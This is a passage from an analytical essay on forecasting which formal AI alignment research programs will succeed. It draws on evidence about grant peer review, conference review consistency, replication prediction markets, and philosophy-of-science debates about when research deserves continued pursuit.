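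Dalrymple also thought ARIA would probably select no team for the dedicated work, but nobody can score that forecast because ARIA cancelled the selection.

### Christiano's open forecasts

Christiano's forecasts of August 2026 are too recent to score. The 10% chance of success that he gives ARC in *Returning to ARC* covers three achievements, all before broadly superhuman AI makes its labour obsolete:

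- ARC can find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently;
- the methods work on models trained on real-world data;
- the resulting estimates are as good as ARC wants, even for questions that sampling can't answer.

Christiano is betting that good explanations exist, which he calls very likely, and that they can be found, which he gives less than even odds. If those chances were, say, 90% and 45%, both bets would succeed about 40% of the time. An overall chance of 10% would then mean that ARC reaches its goals in only a quarter of the cases where its ideas are right, so Christiano must expect other obstacles, such as running out of time.

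The programs could well run out of time. He expects that if existing methods fail, even a successful effort to delay dangerous AI would probably gain months or years, not decades. Mike Winer of ARC says the group has spent little time on what a model should be aligned to and won't be able to test techniques for this "for years".

Christiano's 10% estimate will be hard to judge even in hindsight. Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, put the ambitious plan's chance of success at about 0%. If ARC fails, that would only slightly favour Matolcsi's estimate, because Christiano also thought failure was 90% likely. Only success would be strong evidence for one estimate over the other, in this case Christiano's.

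Christiano also forecasts that if ARC fails, there is a significant probability that it will find out within 6–12 months, which means between February and August 2027. He gives no number, and "significant" could mean 30%, so he won't have been proved wrong if ARC is still unsure in September 2027. But that would give readers reason to doubt that the bet was as quick to test as he suggested.

### Forecasts that nobody can score

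Kosoy has expressed hopes, such as for a more practical logic and an experimental group, but has given no dates, so they can't be checked against a deadline. MIRI's leaders forecast that too little time remained to develop the theory, so they moved to other work. As a result, it will never be clear how far the theory would have got.

Wentworth's 2021 estimate of a better than 50% chance also can't be scored yet, because it depends on when dangerous AI arrives. Nobody has established whether the conditions in Dalrymple's model of international cooperation hold, and ARIA has since changed its focus.

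### Results that would make a program stop

ARC comes closest to naming a result that would make it stop. It is ready to drop any method that doesn't scale as well as training, but it could then continue the program with another method. Winer's "huge red flag" concerns only one part of the agenda, identifying structure in networks and turning it into advice for the estimators, and he sets no deadline. A refutation of the no-coincidence conjecture might change ARC's direction, but the conjecture is hard to test. Christiano names a milestone that would show progress, an explanation of the tiny AlgoZoo networks, but he gives no date for it either.

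Timaeus gave reasons its idea might fail but named no measurement that would have made it stop. When it learned that transitions were not always fast, it adjusted its claim. Kosoy has not named a result that would end the work either.

Wentworth's condition for changing strategy was based on timing instead of a result. In 2021 he said he would change only if AGI were 18–24 months away, and would then build something from the best available understanding. At the end of 2024 he considered a scenario in which AI systems could improve themselves within two to three years, which would have met his condition sometime between the start of 2025 and the middle of 2026. In his 2025 update, he says that he and Lorell plan to keep working mostly on foundations until very late.

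ARIA is the only one of the five known to have cancelled a major part of its plan, and it had not announced a threshold for doing so beforehand. Dalrymple says it hadn't occurred to him that he could leave the selection process so close to the deadline, so people above the programme pushed to stop.

### What caused the revisions

None of the dated forecasts in the table came true early. Most of the misses concern applications, while some of the basic work met or exceeded expectations. Wentworth's theory advanced faster than he had expected in 2022, but his algorithms failed. Timaeus scaled its measurements before it had shown any safety improvement. Two programs are too few to establish a rule, but ARC and infra-Bayesianism have not yet attempted applications, where these two fell short.

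Wentworth's revisions came mainly from failed calculations and a product that didn't work, though the field's failure to converge also counted heavily. ARIA attributes its revision to AI progress. That explanation is plausible, since Dalrymple points to a measured trend, but it is also convenient for the programme because it doesn't fault the original plan. ARIA never ran its test of a certified controller against ordinary ones, so it doesn't know whether the plan would also have failed for technical reasons.

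The two leaders who made clear statements about the speed of AI both underestimated it. At the end of 2024, Wentworth guessed that the excitement about the newest reasoning models was overblown. If so, he expected an AI winter, a collapse in funding and interest, within about a year. Dalrymple reported the opposite trend over the same period.

Faster AI progress gives these programs less time, but it can also speed up their research. Timaeus expected significant benefits from automation in 2025, Lorell got language models to write his proof, and ARC is hiring someone to automate its own work. A forecast that a program will succeed "in time" therefore combines guesses about the mathematics, how much time AI progress will leave, and how much AI will speed up the research. If the forecast is wrong, readers can't tell from that alone which guess was wrong.

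People who avoid giving dates also look better on this record. Timaeus and Wentworth have the most misses because they made the most checkable forecasts, and Kosoy has none because she gave no dates. A funder who counted misses would penalise the two programs that were easiest to hold to account.

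## How well experts predict which research will succeed

Few of the program leaders' deadlines have passed, so their track record is small. Funding agencies and conferences have a much larger one, because their reviewers judge thousands of proposals and papers, and other researchers can later count what came of them. Reviewers are fairly good at spotting weak work but poor at ranking strong work. People do better on narrower questions, such as whether a published experiment will give the same result when someone repeats it.

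### Grant scores and later output

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Panels of scientists score grant applications, and the NIH converts the scores into percentiles, where 0 is best. For decades it mostly funded the best-scoring applications first and worked down the list until the money ran out.

In 2015 two economists compared the percentile scores that review panels gave 137,215 NIH grants from 1980 to 2008 with the papers each grant produced within five years, the citations those papers had received by 2013, and related patents. A score about 10 percentile points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer papers and 14% fewer patents. These differences remained after the economists allowed for each applicant's publications, career stage, institution and earlier grants, and compared grants that the same panel had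 judged in the same year.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, then re-analysed the 102,740 of these grants that had a percentile of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Grants received 9.6 fewer citations on average for each percentile point worse they scored, but the standard deviation around that trend was about 600 citations. The percentile accounted for about 1% of the variation in citations. If you picked one grant at random from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score only 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score, 334 produced no citations.

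### Why both analyses can be right

A difference of 96 citations for every ten percentile points is clear in the average of thousands of grants, but it helps little with a single grant when the scatter is six times as large.

Fang and colleagues also looked at a narrower range of scores, which weakens any predictor. Suppose that scores and output both follow bell curves, and that scores account for 9% of the variation in output across all applications. In the best-scoring fifth, the scores differ much less from one another, but luck and everything else that affects output vary as much as before. The scores then account for only about 2% of the variation, even though the reviewers are no worse.

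Both analyses cover only funded applications. The 2015 study included some with poor percentiles, but we don't know what the rejected applications would have produced with a grant. The data therefore can't show how well panels separate projects worth funding from the rest. Fang and colleagues accept that reviewers can tell sound applications from seriously flawed ones.

*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) suggests that the results fit together if panels can recognise the top 2% and the weak applications but can't rank those between the 2nd and 20th percentiles, where the NIH has to set its funding cutoff. It also suggests that established scientists may get both better scores and more citations because they are established, which could explain the success of the top 2%. The controls in the 2015 study make this less likely but can't rule it out.

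Evidence from other funders is mixed. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) reports that scores correlated moderately with later citations for the 227 projects that one biology funder chose from 2,063. It also cites a review of 105 studies, which concluded that grant review predicts performance weakly at best and that its clearest documented effect is a bias against innovative work. *Supporting grant reviewers through the scientometric ranking of applicants* (2023) describes a study of 13,303 applications in which reviewers' scores hardly correlated with later publications and the applicant's past record was the best predictor.

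Fang and colleagues suggested that reviewers pick out the best 20% of applications and let a lottery or the agency's priorities decide among them. The NIH has since moved away from strict ranking, though not to a lottery. Its *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* describes review scores as "estimates with imperfect discriminative ability". The NIH published the request on 14 August 2026 as part of a strategy that weighs reviews alongside priorities and budgets (Cobb, 2026, *NIH Proposes Changes to Peer Review Reporting Outcomes*).

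### How far reviewers agree

If reviewers disagree about which proposals are best, they can't all be predicting well. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) replicated the NIH review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. The reviewers showed no agreement on quality in either their scores or their written critiques. The outcome of a review seemed to depend more on who reviewed the application than on what it proposed.

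Discussion made the panels look more reliable than they were, because members came to agree with each other but not with other panels. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, reported agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between them.

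But the 25 applications had all won funding, so this experiment also covered a narrow range of quality. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) explains how a narrow range lowers inter-rater reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. If true quality has a variance of 1 and reviewers' errors have a variance of 2, the reliability is 1/3. If only strong applications remain and the variance in quality falls to 0.1, the reliability drops to 0.1/2.1, or about 0.05, even though reviewers' errors are just as large.

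Erosheva and colleagues measured how well reviewers agreed on 2,076 NIH applications of every quality. Reliability was 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three, which is good by a common rule of thumb. When they kept only the best-scoring applications, the estimate was exactly zero for any group smaller than the top 69%. The zero agreement that Pier and colleagues found is therefore compatible with reasonable agreement over the full range, but it still describes the decisions that matter most to applicants near the cut-off.

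Reviewers also agree more often about weak work. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* (2016) found that pairs of reviewers judging whether applications deserved funding agreed on 81–82% of the poorer ones but only 33–35% of the top ones. Reviewers' expertise made no difference to this pattern.

*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, examined 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found a more encouraging average reliability of 0.50 to 0.65. But reliability seems hard to improve. Only 3% of the variation in disagreement came from reviewers who habitually disagreed with the rest, so replacing them would change little. About 24% came from the application, and over half had no identifiable source.

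### Two committees, one set of papers

Machine learning conferences have tested whether independent reviewers would select the same papers. In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, the program chairs of the NeurIPS conference, sent 10% of submissions to two independent committees. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) estimates that rerunning the 2021 review process would change about half of the list of accepted papers, much as in 2014.

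The two committees agreed more than chance would predict, even though half of the accepted list changed. If a conference accepted a quarter of its submissions at random, a second random draw would replace three-quarters of the list. The committees therefore shared some information about quality, though not enough to make any one acceptance secure.

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, so Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, compared the 2014 papers' review scores with their citations. They found no correlation for the accepted papers. They also traced where 680 rejected papers ended up, and among those, higher scores did go with more citations. They concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are an imperfect measure because they reflect fashion as well as quality, but the NIH data support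 the same conclusion.

### Predicting whether a result will replicate

A replication repeats a published experiment with new participants, usually more of them. Whether a finding will replicate is a much narrower question than whether a project will succeed, and it has a yes-or-no answer. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) combined four projects in which researchers forecast replication results before anyone knew them. The forecasters answered a survey and then traded in a prediction market, where a contract paid one token if a finding replicated and nothing if it didn't. A final price of 0.70 can be read as roughly a 70% chance of replication.

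Anna Dreber and colleagues ran the first of these markets, on studies from three psychology journals. Gordon and colleagues counted a forecast as correct if it was on the right side of 50%.

| Project | Findings | Replicated | Market correct | Survey correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (Dreber and colleagues, 2015) | 40 | 38% | 70% | 58% |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
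| Psychology, in many laboratories | 24 | 46% | 75% | 67% |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% |
| All four | 103 | 49% | 73% | 66% |

The seven-point gap between the market and the survey could be due to chance. In economics, a forecaster who predicted that every finding would replicate would have done as well as the market.

The forecasters were too optimistic, giving findings an average chance of replicating of 63% in the markets and 61% in the surveys, when only 49% replicated. Their predictions of failure were more reliable, as only three of the 31 findings that market forecasters expected to fail replicated. Part of the gap between forecasts and results may exist because some replications were too small to detect a real effect, so true findings were counted as failures.

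Much of the forecasters' skill may come from one number in the original paper, the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect. Findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated 74% of the time, and the others 28% of the time. Predicting that only findings at or below 0.005 would replicate would therefore have been right about 73% of the time, as often as the market. In a later project, *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2024), the market opened at prices based on p-values. The opening prices were right 76% of the time and the final prices 69%, so two weeks of expert trading did not measurably improve accuracy, though the sample was small.

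People forecasting a new experiment have no earlier p-value to go on. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* reports little evidence that 39 participants could predict the results for 22 hypotheses in a DARPA social science program. With so few hypotheses and people, the test might have missed a modest ability, and experts have predicted new results successfully in some surveys. Still, judging an alignment program is more like forecasting a new experiment than a replication, because nobody has yet obtained the result.

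In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues took abstracts of neuroscience papers, altered the result in a copy of each, and tested whether language models and human experts could pick the genuine version. The models were right 81% of the time on average, and the experts 63%. This task is easier than real forecasting, because one of the two results must be correct and someone has already chosen an experiment worth doing. The models' higher score still suggests that the literature already contains some of what experts miss.

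### Forecasts over years and decades

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us about the Future?*, had a panel judge them. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, compared with fewer than half in other fields. Computing forecasters could extend a steady trend in cost and performance, an advantage that most fields lack.

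Extending a trend is less reliable when the trend changes. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI performance on several benchmarks a year ahead. They expected the best model to solve 12.7% of a set of competition mathematics problems by mid-2022, but it solved 50.3%. They were slightly too optimistic about how well image classifiers would resist deliberate tampering, a problem closer to safety. They made these errors even though the questions had clear answers, the deadline was short, and they had every reason to take care.

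Specialists did not predict much better. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave an 8.6% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and forecasters with strong records on other subjects gave 2.3%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. A single surprise can't show that either group was badly calibrated, but both erred in the same direction as the benchmark forecasts and the underestimates by Wentworth and Dalrymple.

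### What an alignment program offers a forecaster

Research forecasts are most accurate when the answer comes soon, everyone can agree on it, and many similar cases have already been settled. Forecasters in the replication markets also had a clue whose usefulness they could check against past results.

| | Replicating an experiment | Output of an NIH grant | Fate of an alignment program |
|---|---|---|---|
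| Wait for an answer | Months to a few years | Five years or more | Unknown |
| Outcome | Replicated or not | Papers, citations, patents | Depends on the meaning of "survived" |
| Settled cases | 103 | More than 100,000 | A handful |
| Tested clue | The original p-value | The applicant's record | None |

The program's fate therefore has none of the features that make prediction easier. A forecaster could improve the outcome row by asking whether an independent group will publish a calculation with the formalism by a given date. That question has a clear answer, but it covers only the lowest grade of survival, and there are still too few past programs for a reliable base rate.

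Smaller questions within a program are much better suited to forecasting. Forecasters could predict whether a method that avoids sampling will win the second phase of ARC's contest. They could also predict how often the red team will break into the systems that ARIA's teams verify, since regular attacks will produce a series of comparable results. They could build a record on such questions within a year. They would still have to judge how much they can infer about alignment from results on random networks or firewalls, and no data set exists for that judgment.

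The range problem also applies to these five programs. All have kept skilled researchers and some funding for at least two years, so they have already passed the kind of screening that reviewers do best. Predicting which of them will succeed is like ranking applications between the 2nd and 20th percentiles. Christiano and Matolcsi disagree about ARC's chances, as one would expect from the review data when two well-informed people judge the same proposal.

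If the bias against innovative work carries over to these programs, it would hurt them more than most, because their mathematics is unfamiliar to their most likely reviewers. Forecasters in the replication markets erred in the other direction, overestimating the success rate by more than ten percentage points. They had no stake in most of the findings, so there is little reason to expect better calibration from people who have spent years on a program.

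## Whether resemblance to past successes is evidence

If experts struggle to rank strong projects, a simple rule based on the traits of past survivors might do better, but only if it also accounts for the failures. A trait that every survivor had is useless for forecasting if every failed program had it too. The strength of the evidence depends on how many times as common the trait was among survivors as among failures, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio.

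### A worked forecast

In a hypothetical example, a forecaster lists 12 past programs, of which four survived and eight failed. Three of the survivors and two of the failures had a particular trait. The trait was therefore present in 75% of survivors and 25% of failures, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3.

Suppose also that one program in ten survives overall, so the odds of survival are 1 to 9. For a program with the trait, multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 3 raises the odds to 3 to 9, or a 25% chance. For a program without the trait, the ratio is one third, and the chance falls to about 4%.

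Three of the five programs with the trait survived, but using that 60% as a forecast assumes that a third of all programs survive, as they did on the list. The list contains programs that people remember, and people are more likely to remember survivors, so the base rate has to come from somewhere else. Nobody has a good one for formal alignment programs. With a likelihood ratio of 3, a base rate of 5% gives a forecast of 14%, and a base rate of 20% gives 43%.

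The forecast also depends on how the forecaster counts.

| Change to the imaginary list | Survivors with the trait | Failures with the trait | Likelihood ratio | Forecast from a 10% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 4 | 2 of 8 | 3 | 25% |
| One survivor with the trait becomes a failure | 2 of 3 | 3 of 9 | 2 | 18% |
| Add 16 forgotten failures, 12 with the trait | 3 of 4 | 14 of 24 | 1.3 | 12.5% |
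| Add 16 forgotten failures, none with the trait | 3 of 4 | 2 of 24 | 9 | 50% |
| Add two undecided programs with the trait, and both survive | 5 of 6 | 2 of 8 | 3.3 | 27% |
| Add two undecided programs with the trait, and both fail | 3 of 4 | 4 of 10 | 1.9 | 17% |
| A failure without the trait revives | 3 of 5 | 2 of 7 | 2.1 | 19% |

Changing one disputed verdict lowers the forecast from 25% to 18%. One could easily dispute the verdict on quantilization, which counts as a survivor only if use in research is enough.

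Luck could also produce the original pattern. There are 495 ways to choose four survivors from 12 programs, and 75 of them include at least three of the five programs with the trait. If the trait had no connection with survival, a pattern at least this strong would appear about 15% of the time. People looking for survival traits also consider several at once. With five unrelated traits, the chance that at least one would show such a pattern by luck is about 56%. With three times as many programs in the same proportions, the 15% would fall to 0.6%, but the best-documented past cases number only four.

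Having several traits adds less evidence when those traits tend to occur together. Three unrelated traits, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would multiply the odds by 27 and raise a 10% base rate to 75%. But if the same programs tend to have all three, the second and third traits add almost nothing, and the forecast stays near 25%. Empirical contact and closeness to real training probably overlap, because theories about weights and losses are easier to test experimentally.

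### What the list leaves out

Survivor bias is the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that lasted long enough to be noticed. Here it affects the failures too. People remember tiling agents because the idea was ambitious, but a modest program that failed may have left one paper that nobody cites. If so, modest scope was more common among all failures than among the ones people remember, and it predicts survival less well than it seems to. The bias could also go the other way, as the 50% in the table shows. A forecaster could avoid the bias by following up every entry in a list compiled before the outcomes were known, such as an old register of grants.

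Leaving out undecided programs causes a similar problem unless they resemble the settled ones. Programs that are tested empirically are probably settled sooner, because a failed experiment is hard to ignore, while an abstract program can stay undecided for decades. If so, the settled cases are weak evidence of how abstract programs end.

Some verdicts are also premature. A forecaster who compiled the list in 2015 could have counted singular learning theory as a failure for alignment.

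Finally, the traits may stop predicting survival once funders reward them. If half of the programs without the trait adopted it for show, it would be present in 87.5% of survivors and 62.5% of failures, the likelihood ratio would fall to 1.4, and the forecast would drop to 13%. Modest scope is the easiest trait to fake, since a program can rewrite its proposal. Unpaid use of a formalism by an independent group is much harder to fake. ARC and ARIA both narrowed their goals for reasons of their own, and their scores on some traits rose before anyone knew whether the new goals would work out better.

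### Judging a program by its own progress

The philosopher Imre Lakatos judged a research programme by its own record, not by its resemblance to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that he saw a programme as a series of theories with a shared core, surrounded by auxiliary assumptions that researchers can change. A programme is progressive if each new theory predicts facts that nobody expected and some of those predictions come true. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's mechanics to predict, decades in advance, when and where a comet would return. A programme is degenerating if it makes no new predictions, or if its predictions keep failing and its supporters explain the failures away.

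By this standard, singular learning theory has a mixed record. Wang and Murfet's bracket experiment confirmed a new prediction, but Timaeus weakened its claim about phase transitions when the evidence didn't fit.

Lakatos and his co-author Elie Zahar later counted a known fact as a new prediction if the programme was not designed to explain it and no rival predicted it. Einstein's account of Mercury's orbit qualified. The induction circuit probably doesn't, because researchers had already described it without using singular learning theory.

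Lakatos's standard fits natural latents poorly, because the program has produced theorems but no predictions about observations. In his separate account of mathematics, a counterexample to one step of a proof, but not to its conclusion, is a reason to replace that step. Lorell's replacement for the withdrawn proof followed this pattern. It was mathematical progress, but not evidence about how AI systems represent the world.

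Unlike the trait scores, Lakatos's assessment of a program depends on whether its predictions become bolder over time or its claims keep shrinking. One experiment can earn a program a 2 for empirical contact, and the program keeps that score in either case.

### How long to wait

Lakatos accepted that a degenerating programme could recover. Paul Feyerabend objected in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970) that Lakatos's standard is therefore useless in practice without a time limit, and that any limit invites the question "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?"

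Feyerabend had good reasons for waiting before judging a theory. Theories improve, and experiments can be wrong. Physicists took about 25 years to explain D. C. Miller's odd results from repeating the Michelson–Morley experiment on the speed of light. A theory may also be ahead of the fields it depends on. Testing Copernicus's astronomy required a better theory of motion and an understanding of how telescopes and eyes work, and nobody could expect these to arrive at the same time. Singular learning theory may be a recent example, since it couldn't be applied to neural networks until there was a practical way to sample weights near a trained solution.

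According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos replied that philosophers should appraise programmes but not tell scientists or grant agencies what to do. He allowed researchers to stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admitted its failures. Feyerabend thought a standard with no consequences was hardly different from no standard. The entry, revised in June 2026, still calls this an open problem.

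Anyone who counts a dormant program as a failure in the list of past programs has already chosen a time limit. A funder's decision is easier because ending a grant doesn't require a verdict on the theory. A funder of ARC could set a review for August 2027, the end of the period Christiano gave for discovering failure, and still accept that the idea might revive later.

### Pursuit without belief

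The philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished whether a theory deserves belief from whether it deserves further work. Cabrera, in *String Theory, Non-Empirical Theory Assessment, and the Context of Pursuit*, gives several reasons for this distinction. A scientist can sensibly investigate ten rival hypotheses but not believe them all. Niels Bohr's early model of the atom was worth pursuing even though its assumptions contradicted one another. Whitt, in *Theory Pursuit*, notes that many nineteenth-century chemists used John Dalton's atomic theory in their research but were reluctant to accept it.

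Cabrera rejects the rule that a theory deserves pursuit only if its probability exceeds some threshold, such as 10% or 20%. He argues that an inconsistent theory has a probability of zero but can still be worth pursuing, and that the decision also depends on the resources required and on what else the work might produce. By the same reasoning, singular learning theory could be worth developing even though gradient descent is known not to match its Bayesian learner exactly.

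Laudan proposed pursuing whichever research tradition was solving problems at the highest rate. Von Eckardt (1990) criticises this proposal in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, using cognitive science as the main example. The proposal is hard to apply to a new program because, as *What Should We Do in Science?* points out, a program can't have had much success before anyone has developed it. *Rationally warranted promise* lists several other criteria that philosophers have proposed, including a theory's capacity to generate empirical work and its potential coherence. Cabrera says there is still no widely accepted account of when a theory is worth pursuing.

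### The argument from string theory's predecessors

The closest parallel to forecasting from traits is an argument about string theory, which describes particles as tiny vibrating strings. Testing it directly would take far more energy than any existing accelerator can reach. The philosopher Richard Dawid, in *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence*, argues that a theory can become probable without such tests if decades of searching turn up no alternative and the theory keeps explaining things that nobody designed it to explain.

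He supports this with what he calls the meta-inductive argument. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) summarises it as the claim that a theory that passes such tests is more likely to be true if it comes from a research tradition in which theories that passed them were later confirmed by experiment. Cabrera restates the argument in a form even closer to the trait argument, in which string theory will probably succeed because it shares certain characteristics with successful theories.

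Critics have attacked the argument from several directions:

- Nowry, in a master's thesis, looks for a failure with the same features. Nowry (2024) argues that Dawid's reasoning would have supported Henri Poincaré's theory of the aether, a substance that physicists once thought carried light, just as strongly. Experiments at the Large Hadron Collider have also failed to find the particles predicted by supersymmetry, an idea closely tied to string theory, and Nowry thinks this weakens the record that Dawid relies on.
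- Chall, whose objection appears in *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023), says the argument counts the same evidence twice. A new theory has to reproduce its predecessor's successes, so those successes already count in its favour. Dawid replies that the success of a research method is a separate fact that neither theory predicts.
- *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) doubts that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity fit Dawid's description of earlier theories that physicists first accepted for lack of alternatives.

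A forecaster of alignment programs needs Nowry's method most, because it supplies the data on failures. Chall's objection applies to singular learning theory. The durability of Watanabe's theorems is already a reason to trust the mathematics that Timaeus uses, so it shouldn't count again as evidence that the alignment agenda will last. Dawid's reply doesn't help much here, because there is no long record of researchers successfully turning theorems into alignment methods.

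Dawid concedes, in a reply in *Inference*, that the strength of such arguments must be judged case by case. Cabrera doubts that the meta-inductive argument could ever justify believing a theory, but thinks it can help show that a theory is worth pursuing. Trait-based forecasting has a weaker foundation than Dawid's argument, which is based on several experimentally confirmed theories in one field. Alignment has only two clear survivors, quantilization and debate, which rest on different mathematics and have succeeded only in the sense that other people use them.

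### When AI systems do the research

Past programs are a useful guide only if new ones face similar obstacles. People did almost all the work on the earlier formalisms, but AI systems now do some of the work on new ones.

The best evidence of a change is that language models wrote a proof about natural latents for Lorell after he and Wentworth had failed to find a correct one. If such help becomes normal, programs that would once have stalled for lack of skilled labour may keep going. Outsiders may also find a difficult formalism such as infra-Bayesianism easier to use if a model can do most of the mathematics.

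Other evidence from 2026 suggests that the old obstacles remain. Lorell's proof gave people little insight into why the result holds, and ARC had still not explained a trained network by August 2026. Better theorem-proving would not have removed patterning's need for computing power or for people to choose which bias to correct.

A forecaster who is unsure whether a trait still predicts success can average the two forecasts, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the old record still applies, which gives a forecast of 25%, and a 40% chance that the trait has become uninformative, which leaves the 10% base rate. The combined forecast is 0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 10%, or 19%. The base rate might also have changed. AI labour could raise it, but programs may have less time to find users before AI systems make their work obsolete, which would lower it.

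The traits probably won't all be affected in the same way. Empirical contact should become more informative, because if anyone can easily produce correct theorems, a theorem is weaker evidence that the idea behind it is good. An early signal of failure should also matter more when there is less time to waste. Outside use may become less informative, since a group that spends an afternoon directing an AI system has shown less commitment than one that spends a year learning the subject.

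Modest scope could become more or less of an advantage. Small projects will lose some of their edge if AI makes large ones feasible, but AI systems also need the least supervision on bounded questions with checkable answers. Closeness to real training helps as long as developers keep using similar methods. If AI research changes those methods quickly, a theory of today's weights and optimisers could become obsolete, which is close to Kosoy's reason for not concentrating on deep learning. These are guesses, and checking them will take several more years of outcomes.

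### Forecasting survival and choosing what to fund

The programs most likely to survive aren't always the best ones to fund. Suppose one program has a 25% chance of producing something worth £20 million, and another has a 10% chance of producing something worth £100 million. If they cost the same, the second is the better choice because its expected value is £10 million, while the first's is £5 million. A program can also survive without being useful, or fade and still leave something useful behind, as logical induction did for Appel and Kosoy.

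An early signal of failure can make a program worth funding even if it doesn't improve the program's chance of survival. Suppose a program costs £2 million in its first year and £8 million after that, and has a 10% chance of producing something worth £100 million. On average it only breaks even. Now suppose a test at the end of the first year identifies two-thirds of the programs that will fail, and never rejects one that would succeed. The funder then pays the remaining £8 million only 40% of the time. The expected cost falls to £5.2 million, leaving an average gain of £4.8 million.

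Several programs that are each unlikely to succeed can also be a reasonable bet together. If five programs each had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one would succeed 41% of the time. But these five share some risks. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI progress leaves enough time for any of them, and that if it does, each has an independent 20% chance. Each program still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 34%. A funder can reduce this shared risk by including programs that would be useful on short notice, such as ARIA's verified firewalls, alongside those that need years.

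Shaw (2018), in *Feyerabend's well-ordered science*, argues that influential models for dividing research money wrongly assume that people can predict what future research will find, and proposes a lottery instead. A lottery makes sense for thousands of similar grant applications. But the five programs differ in cost, staff and what they could achieve, so a funder could support several at a modest level and decide on larger grants when the first test results arrive.
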